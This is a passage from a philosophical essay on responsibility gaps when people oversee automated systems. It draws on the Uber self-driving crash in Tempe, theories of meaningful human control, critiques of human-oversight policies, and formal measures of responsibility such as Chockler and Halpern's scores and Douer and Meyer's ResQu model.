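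Some philosophers doubt that tracing is necessary. Matt King, as Flummer recounts in *In Defense of Tracing*, argues that recklessness or negligence fully explains why people are responsible in these cases. On this view, Vasquez took an unreasonable risk by looking down, and her fault was complete before Herzberg died. Uber caught other operators breaking its phone rule, and some of them may have been just as careless but lucky that nobody was crossing the road. If blame depends only on the risk a person took, they deserve as much of it as she does, which is awkward because only her case involved a death.

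### Whether control and knowledge are the right test

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, call the control and epistemic conditions a "red herring" in the debate about machines, because people often lack control and self-knowledge even without a machine. Stereotypes, hunger and fatigue affect people's decisions more than they realise, and the reasons they give afterwards are often invented. Vallor and Vierkant mention an experiment in which subliminal images of the national flag moved voters towards more central parties, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such results can be reproduced. They argue that if such gaps removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

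Vallor and Vierkant favour the view that the purpose of holding people responsible is to make them better at responding to moral reasons. On this view, responsible agency is a skill that takes constant practice, like mountain biking, and people acquire it partly through other people's anger and gratitude. This works only if both sides are vulnerable. A patient can suffer from a clinician's mistake, and the clinician can suffer from the patient's reproach, from guilt and from damage to her reputation. Vallor and Vierkant think autonomous systems lack a person in the clinician's position, and they call this absence a vulnerability gap.

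They support this with two cases. In the first, a clinician makes a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient disabled, and even in hindsight she cannot say why she made it. She clearly must still answer to the patient. In the second, an autonomous system makes the same wrong diagnosis, and a medical professional on a large team only samples its results from time to time. It is unclear who owes the patient an answer. It would be clear that the professional did if she had also invented the system and deployed it alone, even if she understood the error no better. They conclude that a difference in knowledge cannot explain why responsibility is clear in some cases and unclear in others.

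The cases show that a person can owe an answer for an error they cannot explain. But answerability requires less than blameworthiness, and Vallor and Vierkant themselves accept that the clinician may be blameless. Deciding whether she is to blame would require asking what she could have known and done, which brings back the conditions they set aside.

The psychological evidence also concerns a different kind of ignorance. A hungry radiologist may not know that hunger made him hasty, but he knows that he is reading a scan and what a missed tumour could mean. Herbert did not know what he was doing to April, which is much more relevant to blame than the hidden causes of his mood. People also meet these conditions to different degrees. A welfare officer with five minutes for each claim understands far more than one with 30 seconds, even if neither fully understands herself.

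Vallor and Vierkant's example of an airline desk agent supports this point. Automated systems have cancelled a passenger's flight or lost his bags, and the agent can only confirm what is on her screen. She is vulnerable to his anger, but Vallor and Vierkant say he cannot fairly direct it at her, because she did not cause the problem, knows no more about it than he does, and cannot solve it. These reasons concern her control and knowledge. Many overseers are in much the same position, and they become moral crumple zones if others blame them anyway. They lack control and knowledge but are still vulnerable, as Vasquez was when she faced prison.

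Vallor and Vierkant's emphasis on the future is more useful, because it raises the question of what blaming an overseer would achieve. Reproach can teach people to put their phones away, but it can do little for someone whose attention fades after half an hour, however much she regrets it. The same emphasis could justify blaming an innocent overseer, since that might frighten others into greater care. Vallor and Vierkant avoid this by requiring that blame be justified and appropriately directed. They then need a standard for when it is, and the control and epistemic conditions are still the most plausible one. By that standard, Vasquez deserves some blame for looking down, but not for Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car.

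## Whether makers and employing organisations are responsible

Uber's decision to leave Vasquez alone in the car was one of several that other people had made before she took the wheel that evening. Every overseer works under decisions like these. The provider (the organisation that builds the system) makes some of them, and the deployer (the organisation that uses it) makes the rest. The people who make these decisions are further from the harm than the overseer, but they often have more control over how likely it is and more time to think about it.

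### Choices made before the overseer starts work

Somebody has to decide which errors to tolerate. Suppose the welfare office's software scores each claim for its risk of fraud and refuses those above a cut-off. If the cut-off is low, the office refuses many honest people, but raising it means paying more dishonest ones. Typically the provider suggests a cut-off and the deployer can change it. Whoever sets it can't know which honest claimants the software will refuse, but can estimate from tests how many. A learning machine may be unpredictable in each case, as Matthias says, and still have a fairly predictable error rate, at least while new cases resemble the test cases.

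Uber's engineers made such a choice when they delayed emergency braking by a second to reduce false alarms. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that an accident may be nobody's fault, like the collapse of a well-built bridge, if the technology's risks are as low as is technologically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reply that engineers may honestly believe they did all that anyone could reasonably expect when a well-informed outsider would disagree. They point out that courts have moved away from letting the medical profession alone define medical negligence.

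The provider usually designs the interface. An engineer can foresee that a driver will not avoid a crash if the warning comes a fifth of a second before impact. It is harder to foresee that experienced staff will misread a screen that looks clear to its designers, but the provider can find out by watching some of them use it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, discuss a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. She should check before take-off that the system will let her do her job, but she has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of that check. If the system then prevents her from avoiding a collision, through no fault of hers, they may be responsible. Designers therefore have a duty to build systems that operators can check.

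The deployer normally sets the caseload, and the effects of that choice are the easiest to foresee. A manager who allots 30 seconds to each claim can tell, without knowing anything about neural networks, that an officer will miss a forgery that takes five minutes to detect. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a human in the loop must understand how the system works, be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision, and have enough time to review it critically. She doubts that organisations can always find such a person. The manager's best defence is that someone else set the budget, but that person must then explain what they expected the officers to do.

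Providers and deployers share control over training, since providers write the instructions and deployers decide how long staff spend learning them. Both could know that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, so a deployer that relies on a course alone should expect staff to miss some errors. Uber's drills with mock jaywalkers show that somebody there had foreseen the situation that killed Herzberg, but the people who wrote the software either never learned of this or did not change the software in response.

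Whoever decides to deploy the system could have decided not to. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on public roads while knowing that nobody could adequately predict its behaviour, and that the head of a road safety agency can be culpable for allowing it. They are less sure about developers, who have less say. Unpredictability, which Matthias treats as an excuse, may be a reason to blame someone who knew about it and went ahead anyway.

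As with an overseer who accepts her job, foreseeing harm is not enough for blame; the risk must also be unreasonable. Anyone who opens a motorway, for example, can foresee that people will die on it. Uber's removal of the second operator is a strong candidate for an unreasonable risk, because one of its managers urged executives to reverse the decision. Switching off Volvo's automatic braking is less clear, since Uber had a technical reason for it, though the company solved that problem soon after the crash.

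### Many hands

Often no single decision stands out as much as the removal of the second operator did. So many people may contribute to a harm that each contribution seems too small or too innocent to justify blame. Political theorists call this "the problem of many hands", a phrase the American theorist Dennis Thompson introduced in 1980.

Suppose an engineer at the welfare office's software provider knows that the software gets 4 percent of claims wrong, and accepts this because an officer will check every decision. A manager at the office knows that officers will have only 30 seconds for each claim, and accepts this because the software is 96 percent accurate. Neither is foolish to rely on the other's part of the system, but together their choices leave claimants with very little protection. Adding an overseer can therefore make the problem of many hands worse, because it gives everyone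 else a reason to think that somebody will catch their mistakes.

Real systems involve many more people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe an automated car with a driver, a manufacturer, one company supplying the digital systems and another supplying the machine learning, data from other drivers, and separate agencies for technical standards, traffic rules and driving licences. Government systems can be just as complicated. Public bodies pass data to one another and add to it, so a citizen harmed by a wrong entry may not know whom to ask about it.

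Sometimes one of these people was plainly careless, but outsiders can't find out which one. This is a problem of evidence, which better records could solve, and not a responsibility gap. The welfare example comes closer to a real gap, but it is unrealistically simple. In practice, the engineer could have asked how long officers would have for each claim, and the manager could have asked which errors the software tends to make. People can be blameworthy for failing to ask such obvious questions.

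Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gaps philosophers attribute to AI are older problems. These gaps are supposed to arise because AI acts in ways that people do not control, so the argument depends on what sort of agent an AI system is. If it is not a moral agent, or is a moral agent that can't bear responsibility, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. If it is a moral agent that can bear responsibility, we should understand it as we understand responsible collectives, such as companies. According to Llorca Albareda's 2024 summary of the argument, AI adds new things to be responsible for, namely huge databases and the criteria used in training, and has a wider reach than earlier technologies had.

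The reduction to many hands seems right for most joint errors, but perhaps not for all. One person might build a learning system, train it on her own data, test it carefully and use it alone. If it then does something harmful that she could not reasonably have foreseen, Matthias's question still arises, even though only one person was involved. One could reply that the harm is simply an accident. That may be true, but it answers Matthias's question without reducing it to the problem of many hands. Even where the reduction succeeds, a difficulty remains, because the problem of many hands has no generally accepted solution either.

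### Organisations as responsible agents

One proposed solution is to hold the organisation itself responsible. Da Silva notes in *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) that philosophers discuss such gaps in governments and companies as well as in new technologies. Philip Pettit opens *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have shut the doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator light to tell him they were open. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts convicted nobody.

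Pettit argues that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can form judgments about the options, and can act on those judgments. A company with a board, procedures and records can meet all three conditions. He and Christian List also argue that an organisation's judgments can differ from those of its members. Suppose three directors of the welfare office agree to adopt the software if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

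| | Is it accurate enough? | Will officers have time to check it? | Is the backlog urgent? | Personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | Reject |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | Reject |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | Reject |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

Each question gets two votes out of three, so the office adopts the software, although every director thinks it should not. If the software then harms people, each director can truthfully say that she was against it. Pettit would say that the office judged the matter badly and is to blame. A sceptic could answer that the directors saw what the votes would lead to and could have stopped, which is probably true of most boards. But the example shows how an organisation can make a worse decision than any of its members would have made alone.

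Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, are more cautious. They think it is inconsistent to deny that AI systems are moral agents on the grounds that they lack minds, but accept that companies are moral agents in their own right. They therefore treat a company's moral agency as only the combined agency of its members. This lets them consistently deny that AI systems are moral agents, but it has difficulty explaining the case of the three directors, whose individual judgments were all sound. List accepts the comparison between companies and machines. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, he concludes that society should tolerate new forms of AI only if it can fill any responsibility gaps they create.

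The main worry about blaming organisations is that individuals can escape liability. Iris Marion Young, a political philosopher whom Buddeberg discusses, observed that people do this by hiding behind those they work for. For example, saying that "Uber removed the second operator" does not identify who approved the change. A company also cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and its shareholders may end up paying for an executive's decision.

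Pettit thinks that refusing to blame organisations would make it easier for people to escape blame. They could set up a company so that it did something harmful and self-serving while no member did enough to be fully responsible. He holds that the organisation's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility and does not replace it. That seems right in principle but takes some effort to apply in practice, because investigators who have found "the company" at fault have less reason to ask who approved what.

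### Meaningful human control

It would be better to decide beforehand who is responsible. Campaigners against autonomous weapons called for "meaningful human control" because they saw that a person's mere presence is not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) makes the same point about systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities, where a supervisor may have little effect. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned the slogan into a theory, starting from Fischer and Ravizza's idea that control depends on responsiveness to reasons. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

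Tracking requires the whole system of people, machines and organisations to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. The test is how the system would respond if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly, but by detecting snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was not tracking the difference between the animals. Uber's software had a similar fault. The reason to brake was that a person was crossing the road, but the software's predictions depended on the label it had given her. An attentive driver could have made up for this, because the tracking condition applies to the driver and the car together.

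The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. Uber's car responded quite well to its engineers' wish to avoid needless hard braking. It failed to track the relevant reasons only if Herzberg's safety mattered more, which is obvious here, but such priorities will be disputed in other cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and also that a system under meaningful human control can still serve bad ends.

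According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, tracing requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to know enough about what it can and cannot do. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for the system's behaviour, and be able to fulfil that role. A safety director who has read the test results and can halt the programme might meet both requirements, but a welfare officer with 30 seconds for each claim does not.

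Fischer and Tognazzini defend a different kind of tracing, which starts after a harm and looks for an earlier bad choice by the same person, such as Dan's decision to get drunk. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also begin with a drunk driver, but they extend the idea to several people and machines and make it a requirement on design. Meeting the requirement does not show that anybody chose badly. But if an organisation fails to meet it, its directors may be to blame for allowing that, and blaming them would be tracing in Fischer and Tognazzini's sense.

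Meaningful human control does not always require an overseer. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a self-driving car on a dedicated lane with readable signs could qualify without one. The theory is harder to apply in less orderly settings, and *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2025) notes that it still lacks explicit guidelines for safety-critical systems. The phrase "at least one" is also a weak requirement, since a company could meet it by appointing one well-informed official while everyone else stopped thinking about safety.

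### Four responsibility gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the" responsibility gap is really four gaps with different causes.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who is blameworthy for the harm | An avoidable crash that no individual could predict or prevent |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons and actions to one another | A doctor who cannot explain an AI-assisted diagnosis to her patient |
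| Public accountability | The explanation that public bodies owe to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's undisclosed software |
| Active responsibility | Awareness of one's duty to prevent harm, and the ability and will to fulfil it | A manager who considers only a product's technical benefits |

Their "culpability" is what earlier sections called blameworthiness, and the two kinds of accountability are forms of answerability. Active responsibility instead concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong. Uber's self-driving division, which had no safety department, seems to have lacked it.

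A remedy for one of these gaps may leave the others open. An explanation of the software's output could help a doctor answer her patient, but a citizen would not learn from it which contractor supplied the faulty data. A compensation scheme that pays victims without proof of fault closes a gap in liability, but it may leave nobody with a reason to explain the error or prevent the next one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that rich companies can afford to treat damages as a running cost, so public criticism may sometimes influence them more.

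They also apply the scheme to Tempe. Uber chose to test unfinished software on public roads, and Arizona's authorities allowed it because they wanted to attract technology companies. Both therefore seem to bear some culpability, and both owe Herzberg's family and the public an explanation. The public went without one because Polk cleared the company without giving reasons, not because a learning algorithm prevented it.

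Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, denies that there is a culpability gap but accepts that there are gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

### Oversight as a shield

Rules that require an overseer may make it easier for organisations to avoid responsibility. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed systems look safe and shift accountability from the agency leaders and vendors who shaped the systems to front-line staff who had little say in them.

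Green's clearest example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system incorrectly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Green agrees that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The department also used it almost exclusively on Black suspects, although such systems were known to be less accurate on Black faces. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the officers because they had chosen to use the system.

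Agencies can also take credit when an algorithm does well and blame the human reviewer when it does badly. Austria's public employment service promoted an algorithm that assessed job seekers, calling it objective and precise. When critics pointed out its limits, the service described it as merely a "second opinion" that staff would review.

Courts have relied on human review in a similar way. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, provided that the scores did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because the tool is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does change one, the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness remain.

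He proposes reviewing the institution's decision to use an algorithm instead of relying on the overseer's decisions. An agency would first have to justify the use in writing. It would have to show that the use does not cross a moral "red line" and that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and explain how much individual discretion the decision requires. A trustworthy algorithm might make routine decisions mostly alone, while an untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. If the agency planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would need evidence that they can, ideally from experiments first with lay people and then with the staff who would use it. It would also have to keep monitoring the oversight afterwards.

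The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for cities is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. If a system later caused harm, people could read in the published case why the agency had adopted it.

This would have helped in Detroit, where the system's error rate alone should have been enough to reject it. Green's pessimism about overseers needs some qualification, since the child-protection workers in Grimon and Mills's trial used their algorithm well. But his proposal can accommodate this result, because the trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. A more serious difficulty is that small councils may not be able to afford such trials. Approval could also give agency heads a new way to deflect blame. One who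 used to say "an officer checked it" could now say "the council approved it", and responsibility would be spread across one more party.

Green thinks that perfect oversight would not be enough, because some systems would be unjust even if they made no mistakes. An accurate facial recognition system could help a government track its critics. In that case, the overseer's competence makes the system harder to oppose.

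### Taking on responsibility together

Somebody may still be harmed even when an organisation has done everything Green asks. In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby imagine a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He defers to the AI and orders no biopsy, and the patient dies of cancer. Lang and colleagues think that nobody may be to blame for this part of the outcome, but that the people involved should voluntarily take responsibility for it.

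They divide the task by role. The hospital and its staff should explain the decision to the patient and account for the harm, while the developers should anticipate errors and correct the system afterwards. The radiologist might tell the family that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that doing so caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty. The hospital might help with the financial losses.

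Lang and colleagues use Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation" to explain how people could be obliged to accept responsibility for something that is not their fault. An act of this kind is especially praiseworthy, and failing to do it is wrong but not blameworthy. They argue that refusing responsibility is wrong here because everyone involved chose to build or use the system knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways nobody could explain. Refusing also encourages bad habits, such as treating clinical decisions as automatic approval of the AI's recommendation.

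The proposal gives the family someone to talk to, which is valuable, but it does less to solve the problem of explanation. Lang and colleagues say the gaps arise because nobody can explain or reliably correct an opaque system, and volunteering for that duty does not give anyone the ability to perform it. The radiologist can explain why he trusted the AI, but not why it was wrong. The approach also depends on first establishing that nobody was to blame. If a hospital gave its radiologists too little time, an apology should not settle the matter.

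Drawing on Young and the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, Buddeberg argues that everyone who takes part in or benefits from a system that produces injustice shares a duty to change it. This duty includes looking for injustices in how people build and use AI, and asking whether the rules themselves are fair. How much each person or organisation should do depends on their position and power, so a large technology company has to do far more than someone who uses its chatbot.

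She offers this to supplement individual liability, not to divide the blame for a particular error, which it would do poorly. If everyone shares responsibility for AI, Herzberg's family still would not know who should have kept the second operator. The idea is more useful for preventing the next joint error. Young held that even the victims of an unjust arrangement share the duty to change it, partly because they know it best, and Buddeberg stresses that workers usually have to act together to succeed. A welfare officer who complains alone about having 30 seconds for each claim may lose her job. If all the officers complain through their union, she is less likely to lose it, and the manager can no longer say that he could not have known.

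## How responsibility is divided among several contributors

Any blame Uber bears for leaving Vasquez alone in the car reduces her blame for looking down only if each harm carries a fixed amount of responsibility, so that a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. Both sides in a joint error can rely on this assumption, the overseer's lawyer by blaming the software and the software's maker by blaming the overseer.

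### The fixed-total view

In many settings, people assume that responsibility has a fixed total. Some therapists ask patients with excessive guilt to draw a pie chart of everyone who contributed to an event, to show them how small their own share may be. Researchers also build the assumption into their questions. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people rated who was most responsible for a team's outcome on a single slider, with one employee at one end and an AI or a second employee at the other, so they could not answer that both were fully responsible. The mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) likewise gave each party a percentage of the fault.

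Some formal methods also divide a total. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (2026) splits responsibility between two risk factors and the background, and the three parts must add up to one. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, considers every order in which the contributors could be added. Each contributor's share is the fraction of orders in which adding it completes the outcome. A joint error requires both the machine's mistake and the overseer's lapse, so whichever is added second completes the harm, and each gets half. If the harm also required separate failures by two managers, each of the four would get a quarter, and the overseer's share would halve even though she did the same thing.

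A fixed total makes the most sense for compensation. If a family has lost a million dollars, it should receive a million in total, so the driver doesn't have to pay any part that the carmaker pays. The size of the loss sets that total, but this doesn't show that blame must add up in the same way.

In "Sharing Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because other people are responsible too. Alex Kaiserman calls the assumption that it does the "pie fallacy". On his view, how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between them. Other people can still bring those facts about. If someone drugs an overseer and she sleeps through an alarm, she isn't responsible for missing it because she had no control, just as she wouldn't be responsible if she had fainted.

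We can test the two views by imagining two overseers who each approve a wrong output after the same careless glance. The first overseer's machine came from a maker that had skipped its safety tests. The second's came from a maker that had tested it properly, and the error was a fluke. On the fixed-total view, the first overseer is less responsible because the maker shares the responsibility, while the second may bear all of it. That seems wrong, because the overseers behaved identically and neither knew about the tests. The maker's guilt therefore doesn't by itself reduce the overseer's responsibility.

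### How a machine's error can still matter

Responsibility can come in degrees even if it is not a pie to be divided. Kaiserman distinguishes three things that can vary: how much a person's action contributed to the outcome, how far she was responding to reasons when she acted, and how well she could foresee what would follow. The second and third are close to the control and epistemic conditions. A machine can weaken either condition, for example by sounding an alert too late or by giving a convincing but false explanation. Its error then reduces the overseer's responsibility because it limited her control or knowledge, whether or not its maker was at fault.

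Zimmerman and Kaiserman disagree about the first of the three, causal contribution. Suppose two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thinks each assassin is as responsible as if he had killed the man alone. He argues that every cause depends on surrounding conditions. A bullet kills only if the victim isn't wearing a protective vest, and the second bullet is another such condition. Kaiserman replies that the second bullet is a cause, while the missing vest is part of the background. On this view, each assassin only partly caused the death and is less responsible for it than if he had killed the man alone. The same would be true of the first assassin if the second gun had fallen off a shelf and fired by itself.

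A joint error has the same structure, since harm occurs only if the machine makes a mistake and the overseer fails to correct it. On Zimmerman's view, the machine's contribution does not reduce the overseer's responsibility at all. On Kaiserman's, it does if the mistake counts as a cause, but not if it is part of the background. He thinks this depends largely on what is normal or proper in the situation. A routine mistake looks like background, because catching such mistakes is the overseer's job. A bizarre failure that nobody had prepared her for looks more like a cause.

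The same reasoning applies to the people who acted before her. Kaiserman describes someone who plants a bomb and lights the fuse, which goes out. A passing enemy of the victim then relights it. The bomber seems less responsible than if the fuse had burned down, but just as responsible as if lightning had relit it. By contrast, if a later person has no reasonable alternative, we tend to hold the first person fully responsible for what follows. A manager who allows 30 seconds for each welfare claim therefore can't treat a missed forgery as the officer's independent contribution, because officers normally miss forgeries at that pace.

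### Counting the changes

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, gave degrees of responsibility an exact definition. If a party's act was a cause of the outcome, its score is

1/(1 + k)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before that act alone would decide the outcome. A party whose act was not a cause scores 0. When a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and scores 1.

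In a plain joint error, a change by either the machine or the overseer would have prevented the harm, so k is 0 for both. Each scores 1, and the scores add up to 2, so they are not shares of a single whole.

Now suppose that two reviewers must both object to stop the machine, and both stay silent. One objection would not have stopped it, so each reviewer's silence makes a difference only if the other objects. Each reviewer scores 1/2, while the machine's error still scores 1. If either reviewer could have stopped the machine alone, each would score 1. Adding a second reviewer therefore lowers the first one's score only if both must object.

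A lower score doesn't partly excuse a contributor. Each silent reviewer can truthfully say that her objection alone would have changed nothing, but *Who Is Responsible* points out that if this cleared people, criminals could escape blame by recruiting one more participant than the crime required. Kaiserman objects to the measure for a similar reason. Chockler and Halpern give each of two assassins a score of 1/2 if either bullet would have been enough, and 1 if it took both. Kaiserman thinks the scores should be reversed, and suspects that the voting examples appeal to us because we imagine responsibility as a fixed amount to be divided. The scores have no fixed total, but he seems right that a redundant accomplice shouldn't make a killer less responsible.

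A stricter definition, which *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls counterfactual responsibility, gives very different results. Under it, an agent is responsible only if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. An overseer who acts last and can correct the machine meets this test. A maker does not meet it just by being able to build a machine that gets the case right, since the overseer could still override it wrongly. Neither of the two silent reviewers meets it either. This definition captures the idea that the last person to act bears a special responsibility, but it lets the reviewers off too easily. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) proves that when parties decide in turn and each contributes meaningfully, this kind of responsibility will sometimes fall on more than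 one of them.

Chockler and Halpern say that their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternative actions, although moral judgments need both. Their score measures causal responsibility, so Herzberg's decision to cross the road scores 1, the same as the software's error, because she would have lived if she had not crossed. Lagnado and Gerstenberg, in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, describe a candidate for a city council in Kentucky who tied with his opponent on 669 votes. His wife, who worked nights and was training as a nurse, had not found time to vote, and he had told her not to bother. Her vote would have won him the seat, but he didn't blame her.

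Chockler and Halpern add a second measure, the degree of blame, which is the responsibility score a person should have expected to get, given what she believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows who. The one with the live bullet has a responsibility score of 1 and the others score 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Blame can also be calculated from what a person should have believed. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effects then gets a high degree of blame, though he would get 0 if it were calculated from his actual beliefs.

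This approach covers much of the epistemic condition but little of the control condition. An overseer paralysed by fear gets the same scores as one who couldn't be bothered to act. Later work adjusts the approach in other ways. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) takes account of what is normal, which affects what people identify as a cause. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) objects that methods like these and the Shapley value put too much blame on whoever contributes most, and its own method accounts for what each party could be expected to know.

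### The Responsibility Quantification model

Chockler and Halpern's responsibility score applies to a known set of acts and a known outcome. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, wanted a figure that designers could calculate beforehand, showing how much a person contributes on average to the decisions she makes with a machine. In the version they work out, the inputs are how common each kind of case is, how well the person and the machine can each tell the kinds apart, and how much each sort of mistake costs. They assume a perfectly rational person who knows how reliable the machine is. Her share of causal responsibility is

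Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty defined as H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of each possible action. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the machine's output. The person's share is 0 if the output fully determines the action and 1 if the output doesn't help predict it.

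*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) gives the example of an inspector who decides whether to reject factory items, 40 percent of which are defective. Defective items tend to be longer, but their average length differs from that of intact items by only one standard deviation, so she often can't tell them apart. A machine uses separate evidence, on which the two averages differ by 2.3 standard deviations. The inspector gains one point for a right decision, loses one for rejecting an intact item, and loses two for passing a defective one. Under these assumptions, an ideal inspector would get roughly the following results for 1,000 items.

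| | She rejects the item | She passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| Machine flags it as defective (425) | 417 | 8 |
| Machine clears it (575) | 8 | 567 |

She rejects about 42 percent of all items, so the entropy of her decisions, H(Z), is 0.98 bits. Once we know the machine's output, only 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain. Her share of the responsibility is 0.12 divided by 0.98, or 12 percent. She has the final say on every item, but the machine's output alone predicts her decision 98 percent of the time.

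The machine is wrong about 125 of the 1,000 items. This inspector corrects 9 of those errors, or about 7 percent, which leaves 116 joint errors. She also changes 6 correct decisions to wrong ones. She is neither lazy nor biased, and she would score fewer points if she trusted herself more. Douer and Meyer find that when the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling cases apart, the person's share of responsibility falls below 20 percent. They also find that being in the loop or on the loop makes no difference to the share, as long as the person has the same information and enough time.

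The model measures how unpredictable the overseer makes the outcome, which is not quite the same as how much she affects it. An overseer who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would have a share of 100 percent. One who reversed every decision the machine made would have a share of 0, because the machine's output would still predict her decisions perfectly. The formula also assumes that behaviour stays stable, so it is less suited to an overseer who is learning or getting tired.

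### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University, who judged the lengths of rectangles on a screen. Half had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and everyone worked with both a good machine and a poor one. Douer and Meyer compared each theoretical share with the share they calculated from the students' actual decisions. They also asked the students how much they had relied on the machine and how much it had contributed, and turned the answers into a 1-to-7 score for felt responsibility.

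| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Theoretical share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The theory predicted the results well except where a weak student had a strong machine, which is the inspector's situation. Those students contributed almost four times as much as they should have, which made the results worse. They would have done better to follow the machine and ignore the rectangles. A second experiment with 30 students repeated the comparison and measured a share of 43 percent. It also tested a strong machine that was set to give far more weight to avoiding missed defects than the students did. Students relied on it much less, as the model predicted, and their measured share rose to 85 percent.

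People felt more responsible when their measured share was larger, but the feeling depended most on how good the machine seemed. These questions were about contribution, so they are weak evidence of how guilty an overseer would feel after an accident. One further question was whether a person using the machine "remains responsible" for the classification. Weak students with the strong machine gave this an average of 4.3 out of 7, well above the 2.5 for their own contribution. The two questions are not directly comparable, but people may well think that an overseer can be responsible for a decision she contributed little to.

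### Scoring one overseer

An average doesn't show who was responsible for a particular accident. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) therefore adds two measures for single events. The first estimates the share of the relevant information that came from the person rather than the machine, assuming the person combined the two sources properly. The second rates how reasonable the person's action was, given everything they knew. In the paper's example, a woman overrides a correct alarm because her own evidence points strongly the other way. By these measures, she supplies 79 percent of the information and acts entirely reasonably, although her action leads to a loss.

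Suppose the factory's inspector, who approves nearly everything the machine proposes, passes a defective item that the machine wrongly cleared, and the item injures someone. In one version, the item's length is equally common among defective and intact items, so seeing it doesn't help her judge whether the item is defective. In the other, the length is 20 times as common among defective items as among intact ones, and she passes the item anyway. The methods give these results when applied to the factory's figures.

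| Measure | Length tells her nothing | Length strongly suggests a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 | 1 |
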